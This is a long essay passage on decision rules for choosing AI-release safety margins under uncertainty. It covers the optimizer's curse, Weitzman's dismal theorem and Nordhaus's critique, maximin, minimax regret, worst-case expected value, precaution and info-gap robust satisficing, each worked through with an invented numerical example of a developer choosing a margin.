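Suppose three options are all worth zero, and an analyst's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst chooses the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average overestimate rises to about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

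The problem shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects an error in the original simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22. The analyst still picks the best option 73 per cent of the time.

The developer chose the 20-point margin because its estimated loss was the lowest, but that estimate may be too low, for example because the developer underestimated the chance of a 30-point gap. Comparing 30 margins instead of three would probably worsen this problem less than the textbook figure suggests, because that figure assumes unrelated errors, while the estimates for different margins all depend on the same few probabilities.

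Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst writes down a prior, a probability distribution for what options of this kind are usually worth, and a judgement of how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule then combines the two. When both are normal curves, the corrected value is a weighted average,

corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean, with w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²),

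where τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ that of the errors. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves towards the prior mean.

Shrinking the estimates often changes the forecast but not the choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, they shrink in the same proportion and their order stays the same. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses this point in a blog post (*The optimizer's curse*, 2026), where he says the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate of what the decision will achieve, not in the decision itself. In his version of the problem, an analyst averages the estimated values of many separate choices. A developer would make this mistake if it set separate margins for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, then added up the three expected losses to report its total risk. The total would be too low even if each margin were the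 best choice on the evidence.

The choice itself can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins with estimates written on the lids. One lid is marked 50, which is almost exact. The other nine estimates have large random errors, and the highest is 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so a person who takes the box marked 60 gets fewer coins than one who takes the box marked 50.

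The margins in the example have the same structure. The 40-point margin loses 8 units in every listed state, so its expected loss needs little correction. The 20-point margin's expected loss of 5 units depends heavily on a shaky estimate of 2 per cent. Suppose the developer's records show that margins like the narrower one have had expected losses averaging 12 units, with a standard deviation of 4, and that its estimates have typically been off by 4 as well. Then w is one half, the corrected loss is (5 + 12) ÷ 2 = 8.5, and the 40-point margin has the lower expected loss. The developer still follows the expected-value rule, but it chooses more cautiously because it treats its own estimates as evidence of limited quality.

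That step depends entirely on the records. Another commenter under the essay objects that it isn't obvious what prior to use, and a developer that has released only a few models may have little to base one on. A later section discusses how far anyone can trust such inputs. One partial remedy is to focus the next round of tests on the option that currently looks best and try to show that it is worse than it seems.

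### Remote catastrophes

The formulas so far assume that harm is limited, or at least grows only in proportion to the shortfall. If harm has no limit, a state that is almost certainly not real can determine which option the rule chooses. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10 billion units adds 10 units to an option's expected loss, more than any delay in the example adds.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this can arise from ordinary statistical reasoning about a danger with no known upper limit. He called the result the dismal theorem.

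He defines C as people's future consumption after subtracting climate damage, with today's level set at 1. People value an extra unit of consumption more when they have less. In his model, that value is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, which he considers plausible, an extra unit becomes four times as valuable when consumption halves, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

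Weitzman describes the uncertainty using Y, the natural logarithm of C, so the value of an extra unit becomes e^(−ηY). If Y follows a normal curve and its spread, s, is known, the average value of an extra unit is finite. An extra unit is enormously valuable when Y is very low, but as Y falls, the probability falls faster than the value rises.

But nobody knows s. Researchers have to infer it from n observations and what they believed beforehand, which Weitzman represents with a prior proportional to s^(−k). A larger k means stronger prior knowledge. They must then average over all possible values of s. This produces a Student-t curve, which looks much like a normal curve in the middle but has fatter tails. Far from the centre, its height falls only as a power of the distance, with exponent n + k.

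Multiplying the two parts gives the dismal result. If n + k = 10 and η = 2, and we ignore constants, the product of probability and value at a distance of 10 below the centre is 10^(−10) × e^20, or about 0.05. At a distance of 20, it is 20^(−10) × e^40, or about 23,000. The product keeps growing with distance, so the average is infinite. More data raise the exponent, which delays this growth, but no finite amount of data prevents it, because an exponential eventually outgrows any power.

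Weitzman puts a floor under consumption to keep the average from being infinite. He derives the floor from a number λ, roughly the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. With η = 2, a λ of 100 puts the floor at about 1 per cent of today's consumption, and a λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1 per cent. Under the dismal theorem, the now finite average grows without limit as λ increases, whatever the values of n and k.

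In one of his illustrations, λ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends life. Society should then be willing to give up about 83 per cent of its consumption to avoid it. With λ at 100, the same equations give about 33 per cent. Nobody knows whether either value of λ is close to correct.

Weitzman doesn't conclude that people should stop using expected value. He thinks the theorem may remove the need for a separate principle of aversion to unknown probabilities, because under expected utility, an extreme disaster can already matter more when its probability is vaguer. He calls the result a "generalized precautionary principle". This makes it hard to use as evidence that the rule is reckless. On his account, the problem is that the rule can require almost unlimited caution, and how much depends on a number nobody can measure.

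This applies more strongly to some dangers than to others. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen other possible disasters on a comparable scale. He ranks climate change well above the rest, but admits he has little more than raw intuition for doing so. Asteroids worry him less because astronomers know a lot about orbits and past collisions, which makes n large. For an AI developer n is small, because it has seen only a few generations of advanced models.

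A small n widens the margin even if harm stays proportional to the shortfall. Replacing the normal curve from the earlier table with a Student-t curve with three degrees of freedom, centred on 10 points with a scale of 8, raises the 99 per cent quantile from about 29 points to about 46. The margin is still finite, because fat tails make expected harm infinite only when harm grows fast enough with the shortfall to offset the falling probabilities.

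### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus replied to Weitzman in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He accepts that extreme events can matter a great deal but considers the theorem's assumptions very strong.

A simpler version of the theorem in the draft shows how much the result depends on them. Let the probability density of consumption near zero be proportional to c^k, where a smaller k now means a fatter tail, and let α be the degree of risk aversion. Expected utility is finite only if α is less than k + 2. It is finite with α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but not with α = 3.5 and k = 1. Both distributions have fat tails, so a fat tail alone does not stop expected utility from being finite.

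Nordhaus then estimated how fat the tail is from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates of the tail parameter mostly lay between about 2.3 and 4.5. With a parameter of 3, the dismal result would require a risk aversion of at least 4, twice the value in Weitzman's examples. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but weaker evidence about a danger without precedent, since every country in the data belonged to a world that was still functioning.

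Nordhaus uses an asteroid example to challenge the assumption of unlimited loss. Suppose the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should spend the money whether the chance of a collision is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and proposes that near-zero consumption is extremely bad but not infinitely so.

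He also points out that Weitzman's theorem concerns the expected value of the future and does not include policy choices, while a decision-maker needs to know how much each option would change that value. If nothing can prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, they should not affect what anyone does. An AI developer can likewise ignore many of the most extreme states and count only the remote disasters that a wider margin would make less likely. A catastrophe that is equally likely with a 20-point margin and a 40-point margin gives no reason to prefer either. This holds only if the developer compares the margins state by state before averaging, because it cannot subtract one infinite total from another.

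Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered the first of the two papers. He agreed that analysts can easily remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or changing the utility function, but the result then depends on where and how they do this. Weitzman added that Nordhaus objects to a utility function for producing extreme results but uses it in his own climate models, which suggests that those models also depend on the choice of function.

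The two also disagree about waiting. A fat tail matters less if people can learn quickly that trouble is coming and reverse course. Weitzman accepts this for pollutants such as ozone that soon clear from the air. But he roughly estimates that 35 per cent of any carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere remains after 100 years and 20 per cent after 1,000. AI releases also vary in how easily they can be reversed. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose files thousands of people have downloaded, so the same test results could justify a narrower margin for the hosted model.

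### What a limit on the loss changes

If the utility function is bounded, no outcome counts for more than a fixed loss B. An outcome with probability q can then add at most q × B to the expected loss. This amount approaches zero as q does, so the dismal theorem no longer applies.

In the example, the 20-point margin leads the 40-point margin by 3 units. If there is also a remote catastrophe that only the wider margin would prevent, the developer should switch to 40 points when q × B exceeds 3. The catastrophe therefore cannot justify the switch if its probability is below 3 in a million when B is 1 million units, or below 3 in a billion when B is 1 billion. The developer avoids the absurd conclusion in Nordhaus's asteroid example, but Weitzman's objection still holds, because no test will show whether the probability is nearer to one in a million or one in a billion.

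A drawback of a low cap is that a developer who assigns the full million units to a disaster that kills ten million people cannot treat one that kills a billion as any worse. The developer could raise the cap to distinguish between them, but then smaller probabilities start to matter again.

Some analysts ignore probabilities below a cut-off. Weitzman thinks such cut-offs are arbitrary, and objects to setting a probability to exactly zero just because it is small and imprecise. The result can also depend on how finely the developer divides its list of risks. Ten routes to the same disaster, each with a probability of one in ten million, would all fall below a cut-off of one in two million, although their combined probability is above it.

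Remote possibilities don't always favour caution, either. Sunstein describes "miracles", technologies with a small or unknown chance of extraordinarily large benefits, as a possible counterpart to worst cases. A developer that includes a tiny chance of unlimited loss in its calculation needs a reason to exclude a tiny chance of unlimited gain. A later section covers economic models that weigh AI's benefits against the risk of extinction.

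Nordhaus offers a way to check whether the tail is a problem in a particular case. Planners might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and decide to allow no buildings within 100 metres of a fault. They can then repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on. If the distance stops changing much, they can stop. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best distance. A developer could do the same with ever rarer capability gaps. With a normal curve and proportional harm, the margin would stay close to 28.6 points. If the margin kept widening, the developer would have to set a limit on the loss to get an answer, and its choice of limit might affect the margin more than its test results did.

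## The case for guarding against the worst case

The expected-value rule depends on the probabilities of rare and terrible states, which developers have the least evidence about. Rules that guard against the worst case depend on these probabilities less, or not at all. In the invented example, the expected-value rule leads to a 20-point margin. Maximin and minimax regret lead to a 40-point margin, and so does worst-case expected value if the developer has even modest doubts about its probabilities.

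### Maximin and minimax regret

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in a 1950 book. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) recounts that Leonard Savage reviewed the book a year later and thought that considering only the worst states was too pessimistic. He proposed minimax regret instead.

| Safety margin | Largest loss | Regret if the gap is 5 | Regret if the gap is 15 | Regret if the gap is 30 | Largest regret |
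|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 101 | 0 | 98 | 93 | 98 |
| 20 points | 103 | 2 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| 40 points | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

Under maximin, the developer compares the largest loss each choice could bring and keeps 40 points because its largest loss, 8 units, is the smallest. Under minimax regret, it compares how much more each choice could lose than the best alternative. Keeping 40 points loses 7 units more than necessary if the gap is only 5, while keeping 20 loses 95 more than necessary if the gap is 30, so the developer again prefers 40.

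Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices when a large margin causes a large loss. Suppose the 40-point margin leads to a loss of 60 units instead of 8. The largest losses are then 101, 103 and 60. Under maximin the developer still keeps the 40-point margin, even though it would lose 57 units less with the 20-point margin in two of the three states. The largest regrets become 98, 43 and 59, so under minimax regret it chooses the 20-point margin. The developer gives up the 40-point margin once the loss from that margin exceeds 5 units under the expected-value rule, 52 under minimax regret and 101 under maximin.

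Maximin can also lead to too little caution. If the 40-point margin is unavailable, perhaps because the model has already scored 70, the developer has to choose between largest losses of 101 and 103. It keeps 10 points to save 2 units of delay, although the 20-point margin would also have protected it against a 15-point gap. A 30-point gap defeats both margins, and under maximin nothing else matters. Under minimax regret, the largest regrets for these two margins are 98 and 2, and the developer keeps 20 points. (The regrets have changed because they depend on which options are available, a feature that a later section examines.)

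A longer list of dangers can have the same effect. If the developer adds a 50-point gap, which no margin would cover, the largest losses become 101, 103 and 108. The developer would now keep only 10 points under maximin, but still 40 under minimax regret.

The developer can also use minimax regret to decide how good a test must be before relying on it. Manski shows that when someone uses sample data to choose between two treatments, the regret in each state is the probability of choosing the wrong one times the resulting loss. The extra round of elicitation from the previous section catches 80 per cent of 30-point gaps. If the developer keeps a 20-point margin unless the test raises an alarm, the test will miss a 30-point gap 20 per cent of the time, for a regret of 0.20 × 95 = 19 units. Keeping 40 points without testing would limit the regret to 7. A test would therefore have to catch about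 93 per cent of such gaps to justify narrowing the margin when there is no alarm, whereas the expected-value developer was willing to rely on the 80 per cent test.

A planner who can give different patients different treatments minimizes maximum regret by mixing treatments, which Manski compares to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. A developer might imitate this by giving some customers early access under the narrower margin. If harm were proportional to the number of users, giving 7 per cent of them access under the 20-point margin and the rest under the 40-point margin would lower the largest regret from 7 units to 6.65. This small gain would disappear if a single customer could use the model to do the full harm.

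Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory does not rank these rules. When each option does best in some state, as each of these margins does, the theory offers only "reasonable" ways to choose.

### Worst-case expected value

Under maximin or minimax regret, a developer treats a 30-point gap the same way whether its probability is one in three or one in a million. Under worst-case expected value, the developer can use whatever evidence it has about that probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this rule its standard form in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), and a later section covers the assumptions from which they derived it.

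A common way to build the set of plausible distributions that the rule requires is to start with a best guess and allow for the possibility that it is badly wrong. In the example, the developer gives a weight of 1 − ε to its probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and a weight of ε to any distribution at all. In the least favourable case, the whole of ε falls on the state in which the margin does worst. The worst expected losses are then:

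- 10 points: (1 − ε) × 11 + ε × 101 = 11 + 90ε
- 20 points: (1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 103 = 5 + 98ε
- 40 points: 8, whatever ε is

| Weight on an arbitrary distribution (ε) | 10 points | 20 points | 40 points | Margin the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 5 | 8 | 20 points |
| 1 per cent | 11.9 | 6.0 | 8 | 20 points |
| 5 per cent | 15.5 | 9.9 | 8 | 40 points |
| 10 per cent | 20 | 14.8 | 8 | 40 points |
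| 100 per cent | 101 | 103 | 8 | 40 points |

The top row is the expected-value rule and the bottom row is maximin. The developer switches to 40 points when 98ε exceeds 3, or when ε exceeds about 3.1 per cent. At that weight, the least favourable distribution gives a 30-point gap a probability of 0.969 × 0.02 + 0.031, or 5 per cent, the same probability at which the developer switched under the expected-value rule. The developer still weighs delay against harm in the same way, but acts on the highest probability it finds plausible instead of its best guess.

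Choosing ε may be no easier than choosing the original probabilities. The developer could check how often its past estimates of capability gaps turned out badly wrong. One failure in 20 would suggest setting ε at 5 per cent, which is enough to justify the wider margin. But the developer would need data from hundreds of models to tell a failure rate of 5 per cent from one of 3 per cent, and no developer has that many.

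*Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers a rationale for using the worst expected value. In its terms, one option is objectively rational to choose over another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. With ε at 1 per cent, the 20-point margin passes this test against the 40-point margin, because its worst expected loss is about 6 and the 40-point margin's loss is 8. With ε at 5 per cent, neither margin passes against the other. The 20-point margin's expected loss is 5 under the best guess, which is better than 8, but 9.9 under the least favourable distribution, which is worse. The developer still has to choose, and on this account it is subjectively rational to go by the worst expected result.

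The 40-point margin's loss never varies, so a developer that uses this rule will switch from it to a narrower margin only if the narrower one does better under every distribution the developer finds plausible.

### The precautionary principle

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, distinguishes two versions of the precautionary principle. The weak version holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to avoid taking precautions. The strong version holds that people must take serious measures if they cannot rule out serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to the strong version in 2025, when they added safeguards to models for which they could not rule out dangerous capabilities. According to Buchak, critics of the strong version say that it is vague, lacks an adequate justification, and considers only one kind of worst case although every policy carries some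 risk of harm.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make the principle more precise by specifying when maximin is appropriate. He adopted three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice:

1. The decision maker has no reliable probabilities.
2. The decision maker cares little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin excludes could lead to outcomes the decision maker can hardly accept.

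Gardiner imagines someone choosing between two gambles. The first pays $100 or gets them shot, and the second pays $50 or gets them a slap on the wrist. If they know nothing about the odds, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. But if they knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million, they might reasonably take the first gamble. Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest degree, and he described it as a rule of thumb for special circumstances.

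Gardiner also requires the threat to be credible. This matters in practice because the developer can change the margin that maximin selects by removing the 30-point gap from its list or adding a 50-point one. Dominitz and Manski warn that a list that is too short reflects unjustified certainty, while one that is too long ignores credible evidence. Deciding which threats are credible seems to require some rough judgement of probability.

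Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops could meet his conditions. *There is no core to precaution* argues that his version does not capture people's intuitions about such cases, and that no single decision rule or formula can. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation that do not fit on a scale from weak to strong. An AI developer can likewise take various precautions, such as releasing a model in stages, monitoring its use or keeping the ability to withdraw it, and the size of the safety margin does not reflect any of these choices.

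Even where nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein sees difficulties with maximin when removing the danger would be very expensive or sacrifice very large gains. In later work, he suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by guarding against it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first, but that seems right only if the difference between −5 and −6 is very important, such as a matter of life and death.

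Sunstein also applies this reasoning to AI. He doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the probability of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10 per cent or 60. He also points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Even so, he thinks strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable if waiting for more evidence would be unwise, and he includes AI among his examples. He does not claim that decision theory proves this.

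### Harsanyi's objection

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi criticises Rawls's use of maximin, arguing that the rule would lead to absurd decisions. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. They would have to fly to take the Chicago job, and the plane might crash. Under maximin they must take the tedious job, however safe flying is, because death is the worst possible outcome.

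The same objection applies to the developer. If it had excellent evidence that the chance of a 30-point gap was one in a billion, maximin would still require the 40-point margin. The developer would accept 5 extra units of delay to avoid an expected harm of one ten-millionth of a unit.

Defenders can reply that neither case meets Gardiner's conditions. The New Yorker has reliable probabilities, because airlines have detailed records of crashes, and also cares about having the better job. This reply works, but defenders who make it must accept that maximin is not a general rule for rational choice.

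Some economists also argued that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this argument when people have no probabilities, because it assumes that they do. He accepts that a version of it could work when they know a range of probabilities. If the developer knows that the probability of a 30-point gap is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, it can use the upper figure. The expected loss from the 20-point margin is then at most 3 + 0.0005 × 100 = 3.05 units, well below 8. Worst-case expected value therefore leads to the narrower margin, unlike maximin. Developers are more likely to know a range than to know nothing, so worst-case expected value is easier for them to defend than maximin.

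Buchak proposes another way to be cautious without ignoring likelihood. In her theory, a decision maker gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify, but still gives better ones some weight. With the 20-point margin, the developer's worst loss is 103, and it has a 98 per cent chance of doing 100 units better. A risk-avoidant developer multiplies those 100 units by less than 0.98. Buchak illustrates this by squaring the probability, which gives a risk-weighted loss of 103 − 0.98² × 100, or about 7.0. The developer would keep the 20-point margin, since the 40-point margin loses 8. A more cautious developer who cubed the probability would get a loss of about 8.9 and keep the 40-point margin.

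A risk-avoidant developer would stay cautious even if it learned the exact probabilities, whereas a developer that uses worst-case expected value would then return to the ordinary expected-value rule. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does.

Buchak also gives an ethical reason for caution on other people's behalf. She argues that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should presume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Her concern is with future people who will live with the effects of climate policy. The argument seems to apply to AI releases too, because many of the people a dangerous model could harm have no say in the developer's decision.

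### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend precaution even when the probabilities are known and small. They limit the principle to harm that can spread through a whole system and lead to "ruin", a loss from which there is no recovery. For harm that stays local, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

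One of their arguments is that a small risk of ruin becomes large when it is repeated. Someone who takes a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin once will almost certainly survive. If they take it 1,000 times, their chance of ruin is about 10 per cent, and at 10,000 times it is about 63 per cent. The developer in the previous section made 100 decisions with 20-point margins and expected two of its models to pass the threshold. If each breach meant ruin, its chance of getting through all 100 decisions would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so the average loss per decision would be of little use to it.

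Ruin becomes certain in the long run only if the risk from each release does not fall fast enough. If the developer started with a 2 per cent risk and halved it with every release, its total risk would never exceed 4 per cent. The argument from repetition therefore supports limiting the total risk from all releases, but does not by itself show that every release needs the widest possible margin. A developer could meet such a limit by widening its margins over time.

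Taleb and colleagues go further and treat the harm from ruin as infinite, because it lasts for all future time. Any probability of ruin above zero then outweighs every finite benefit. Nordhaus's asteroid example, in which people would spend trillions of dollars to avoid a collision however improbable, counts against this step too. If the harm is infinite, the developer also cannot rank its options. Suppose a breach means ruin, and the risk is 10 per cent with the 10-point margin and 2 per cent with the 20-point margin. Both margins then have an infinite expected loss. Taleb and colleagues would tell the developer to avoid both, but that does not help if every option carries some risk. Minimising the probability of ruin is a more workable rule for such cases.

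They believe analysts can tell whether harm could spread by studying how a system is connected, without estimating the probability of harm. They would therefore severely restrict genetically modified crops but not nuclear energy, which they consider more limited and better understood. Sunstein, however, thinks genetically modified crops now look badly out of date as an example of a case for maximin, which is a reason for caution about placing a new technology in the same category.

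### Precaution as a legal duty

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already requires states to take precautions against human extinction caused by AI. They base this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to states' duty of due diligence where there are plausible signs of danger.

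The law is less settled than their conclusion suggests, and they cite some of the contrary evidence. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. Much of the case law also concerns the environment or public health, so applying it to AI relies on analogy.

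Druzin and colleagues distinguish cost-effectiveness analysis, which looks for the least expensive way to achieve a given level of protection, from cost-benefit analysis, which also considers whether that level is worth having. A developer concerned only with cost-effectiveness might look for safeguards that give the protection of a 40-point margin with less delay, but it would not ask whether 20 points would be enough. Druzin and colleagues note that even Sunstein, whose work opponents of precaution often cite, has written that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" for catastrophic risks without known probabilities. Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis reply that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about the existential danger, so regulators should wait until they know more.

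Druzin and colleagues place the duty on states, and acknowledge that international human rights law does not currently oblige private companies to take precautions against AI as an existential threat. Even if they are right, a developer would have to keep a wider margin only once a government had turned the duty into domestic law, and that law would still have to specify how wide.

### Whether an AI release meets the conditions

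Gardiner's requirement that there be no reliable probabilities holds for some AI dangers more than for others. A developer that has tested several models and watched how people use them may know roughly how often it underestimates their capability by 5 or 15 points. It may have no past cases of a 30-point gap that led to a catastrophe. Even then, the lack of an exact probability matters only if the plausible range includes the 5 per cent switching point, as a range of 1 to 10 per cent does.

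Whether the developer has little to gain from a narrower safety margin depends on the precaution. Withholding a model for a year sacrifices far more than filtering some of its answers. A delay sacrifices less than a ban, because most of the benefits still arrive later. The developer is poorly placed to judge this condition alone, because it would lose the revenue from a delayed model, while much of the harm from a dangerous one would fall on other people. If it considers only its own interests, it will tend to judge precautions too expensive.

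Passing a danger threshold also doesn't always lead to an outcome that people can hardly accept. A developer may be able to correct a small breach by adding safeguards. The condition is easier to meet for a model that could help someone start a pandemic than for one that makes fraud somewhat easier. In the example, a breach adds 100 units of loss and keeping the widest margin loses 8, but these figures alone don't show that the breach would be intolerable. The wide margin must also make the terrible outcome avoidable. It may not do so if another company releases a similar model or if caution has catastrophic risks of its own, the subject of a later section.

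When an AI release clearly meets all the conditions for maximin, a developer may not need it, because the expected-value rule already favours most precautions that require little sacrifice and could prevent a very large harm. Sunstein considers a related objection, that maximin becomes trivial if people use it only when precaution requires almost no sacrifice.

The rules are most likely to disagree when the harm would be catastrophic, the precaution requires a large but tolerable sacrifice, and the evidence fits probabilities both above and below the point where the decision would change. A developer might have to decide whether to hold back a model for six months because of a danger whose probability it estimates at between 1 and 10 per cent. Gardiner's conditions don't settle this case, because six months of lost use is neither trivial nor ruinous. If the developer uses worst-case expected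 value, it will act on the 10 per cent figure and have to defend it as a plausible upper limit.

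## The case for outcomes that are good enough across many futures

A developer that uses worst-case expected value has to decide how wrong its probabilities might be before it can choose a safety margin. Under robust satisficing, it instead decides what result it needs, then chooses the margin that can tolerate the largest errors in its estimates while still achieving that result.

### From Simon's satisficing to info-gap theory

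In the 1950s the social scientist Herbert Simon described satisficing as a way of searching. Someone looking for a flat sets a minimum standard, views flats one at a time and takes the first that meets it. They may miss a better flat, but they save the effort of finding it. A developer could choose a margin this way. If it considered an expected loss of 10 units good enough and started with the narrowest margin, it would reject 10 points (an expected loss of 11) and accept 20 points (an expected loss of 5) without considering 40.

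Robust satisficing keeps Simon's minimum standard, but the decision maker compares all the options side by side instead of searching until one meets it. As Mogensen and Thorstad point out, robust satisficing therefore can't be justified by the effort that Simon's method saves. Its justification has to be that it protects against error.

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, of the Technion in Israel, built a formal theory around this idea, which he calls info-gap decision theory. Ben-Haim (2010) starts with a best guess of some unknown quantity and surrounds it with a family of ever larger sets. Each set contains all the values within a distance α of the guess. Nobody knows how large α should be. The robustness of an option is the largest α at which the option still gives an acceptable result for every value in the set. For a margin m, a capability gap g and a largest acceptable loss L*, the robustness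 function is

α̂(m, L*) = the largest α such that L(m, g) ≤ L* for every gap g within α points of the best guess.

Suppose the developer's best guess is a gap of 5 points, but the gap could be any size. The 20-point margin loses 3 units unless the gap exceeds 20 points. If a loss of 10 units is acceptable, the guess can be up to 15 points too low with this margin. It can be up to 5 points too low with the 10-point margin and up to 35 with the 40-point margin. The developer therefore chooses the 40-point margin, which tolerates the largest error, without using any probabilities.

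In *Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, Ben-Haim (2020) contrasts this with optimising, picking the option that performs best if the guess is right. An optimiser who trusted the guess of 5 points would keep a 10-point margin and lose only 1 unit, but would have little room for error. Ben-Haim also defines a function for good luck, the smallest error that would make an unexpectedly good result possible. If the best guess were 15 points, a developer with a 10-point margin could still lose just 1 unit, but only if the guess was at least 5 points too high. Ben-Haim thinks designers are usually right to concentrate on robustness.

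### How the required outcome changes the margin

The uncertain quantity can also be a probability distribution. With a weight of ε on an arbitrary distribution, as in the previous section, the worst expected losses from the 10-, 20- and 40-point margins are 11 + 90ε, 5 + 98ε and 8 units. The developer can solve for the largest ε at which each margin is still good enough, instead of choosing ε in advance. If the limit is 10 units, the 20-point margin meets it when 5 + 98ε ≤ 10, which is true for ε up to about 5.1 per cent.

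| Largest acceptable expected loss | ε that 10 points tolerates | ε that 20 points tolerates | ε that 40 points tolerates | Margin the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | fails | fails | fails | none is good enough |
| 6 units | fails | 1.0 per cent | fails | 20 points |
| 8 units | fails | 3.1 per cent | any | 40 points |
| 10 units | fails | 5.1 per cent | any | 40 points |
| 12 units | 1.1 per cent | 7.1 per cent | any | 40 points |

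A stricter limit leads to a smaller margin here. With a limit of 10 units the developer keeps a 40-point margin, and with a limit of 6 it keeps a 20-point margin. The 40-point margin always loses 8 units through delay, so it cannot meet the stricter limit. The 20-point margin meets it only if the developer's probabilities are almost right.

Robust satisficing can favour a margin with a higher worst-case expected loss. Suppose the developer has good reason to set ε at 5 per cent. The expected loss could then be as high as 9.9 units with the 20-point margin, but would be 8 with the 40-point margin. A robust satisficer who requires a loss of no more than 6 would still keep the 20-point margin. Ben-Haim defends this kind of choice on the grounds that there is no point in guaranteeing an unacceptable result. That is convincing when the requirement marks a real threshold, as when a company would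 go bankrupt if it lost more than 6 units. But if someone picked 6 because it seemed ambitious, a sure loss of 8 is only slightly worse than the target, and risking a loss of 9.9 to avoid it is hard to justify.

The developer can avoid some of this trouble by setting separate limits on harm and delay, since info-gap theory allows several requirements at once. Suppose it accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the danger threshold. The 20-point margin meets this limit up to an ε of about 3.1 per cent, and the 40-point margin meets it for any ε. If the developer tightens the limit to 1 per cent, only the 40-point margin is acceptable. A stricter limit on harm alone never leads to a narrower margin. The reversal in the table happens because the expected loss combines harm with delay, so a developer that lowers the combined limit also becomes less willing to wait.

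### Maximin near a guess

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has criticised info-gap theory in many papers. In *A Classical Decision Theoretic Perspective on Worst-Case Analysis* (2011), he calls the theory's robustness model "a Maximin model in disguise".

Suppose the developer chooses a margin and a distance α together. The developer scores α points in each state where the margin meets the requirement and zero where it doesn't. The worst score among states within α of the guess is α if the margin meets the requirement in all of them, and zero if it fails in any. Maximin means picking the pair with the highest worst score, and that pair contains the margin with the greatest robustness.

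Ben-Haim accepts that robust satisficing and maximin are closely related, and that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer as following maximin by assuming that the person has a suitable belief about how large the error could be. But he argues that people using maximin must already know how far wrong the guess could be, whereas a robust satisficer needs to know only what result is required. The two rules can also lead to different choices with the same information. In the example, a developer that sets ε at 5 per cent and minimises the worst expected loss keeps 40 points, while one that requires 6 units keeps 20. Sniedovich's rejoinder, *When the Info-Gap Spin Goes Marching in!*, dismisses such replies as a diversion from the mathematical relation between the two models. He seems to be right about the mathematics, but the two rules can still give different advice.

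His other objection matters more to a developer. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* argues that the robustness model is inherently local and so cannot deal with severe uncertainty. The developer starts at the best guess, moves outwards and stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond that point affects the ranking of decisions. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) adds that the model isn't designed to find the decision with the widest range of satisfactory outcomes.

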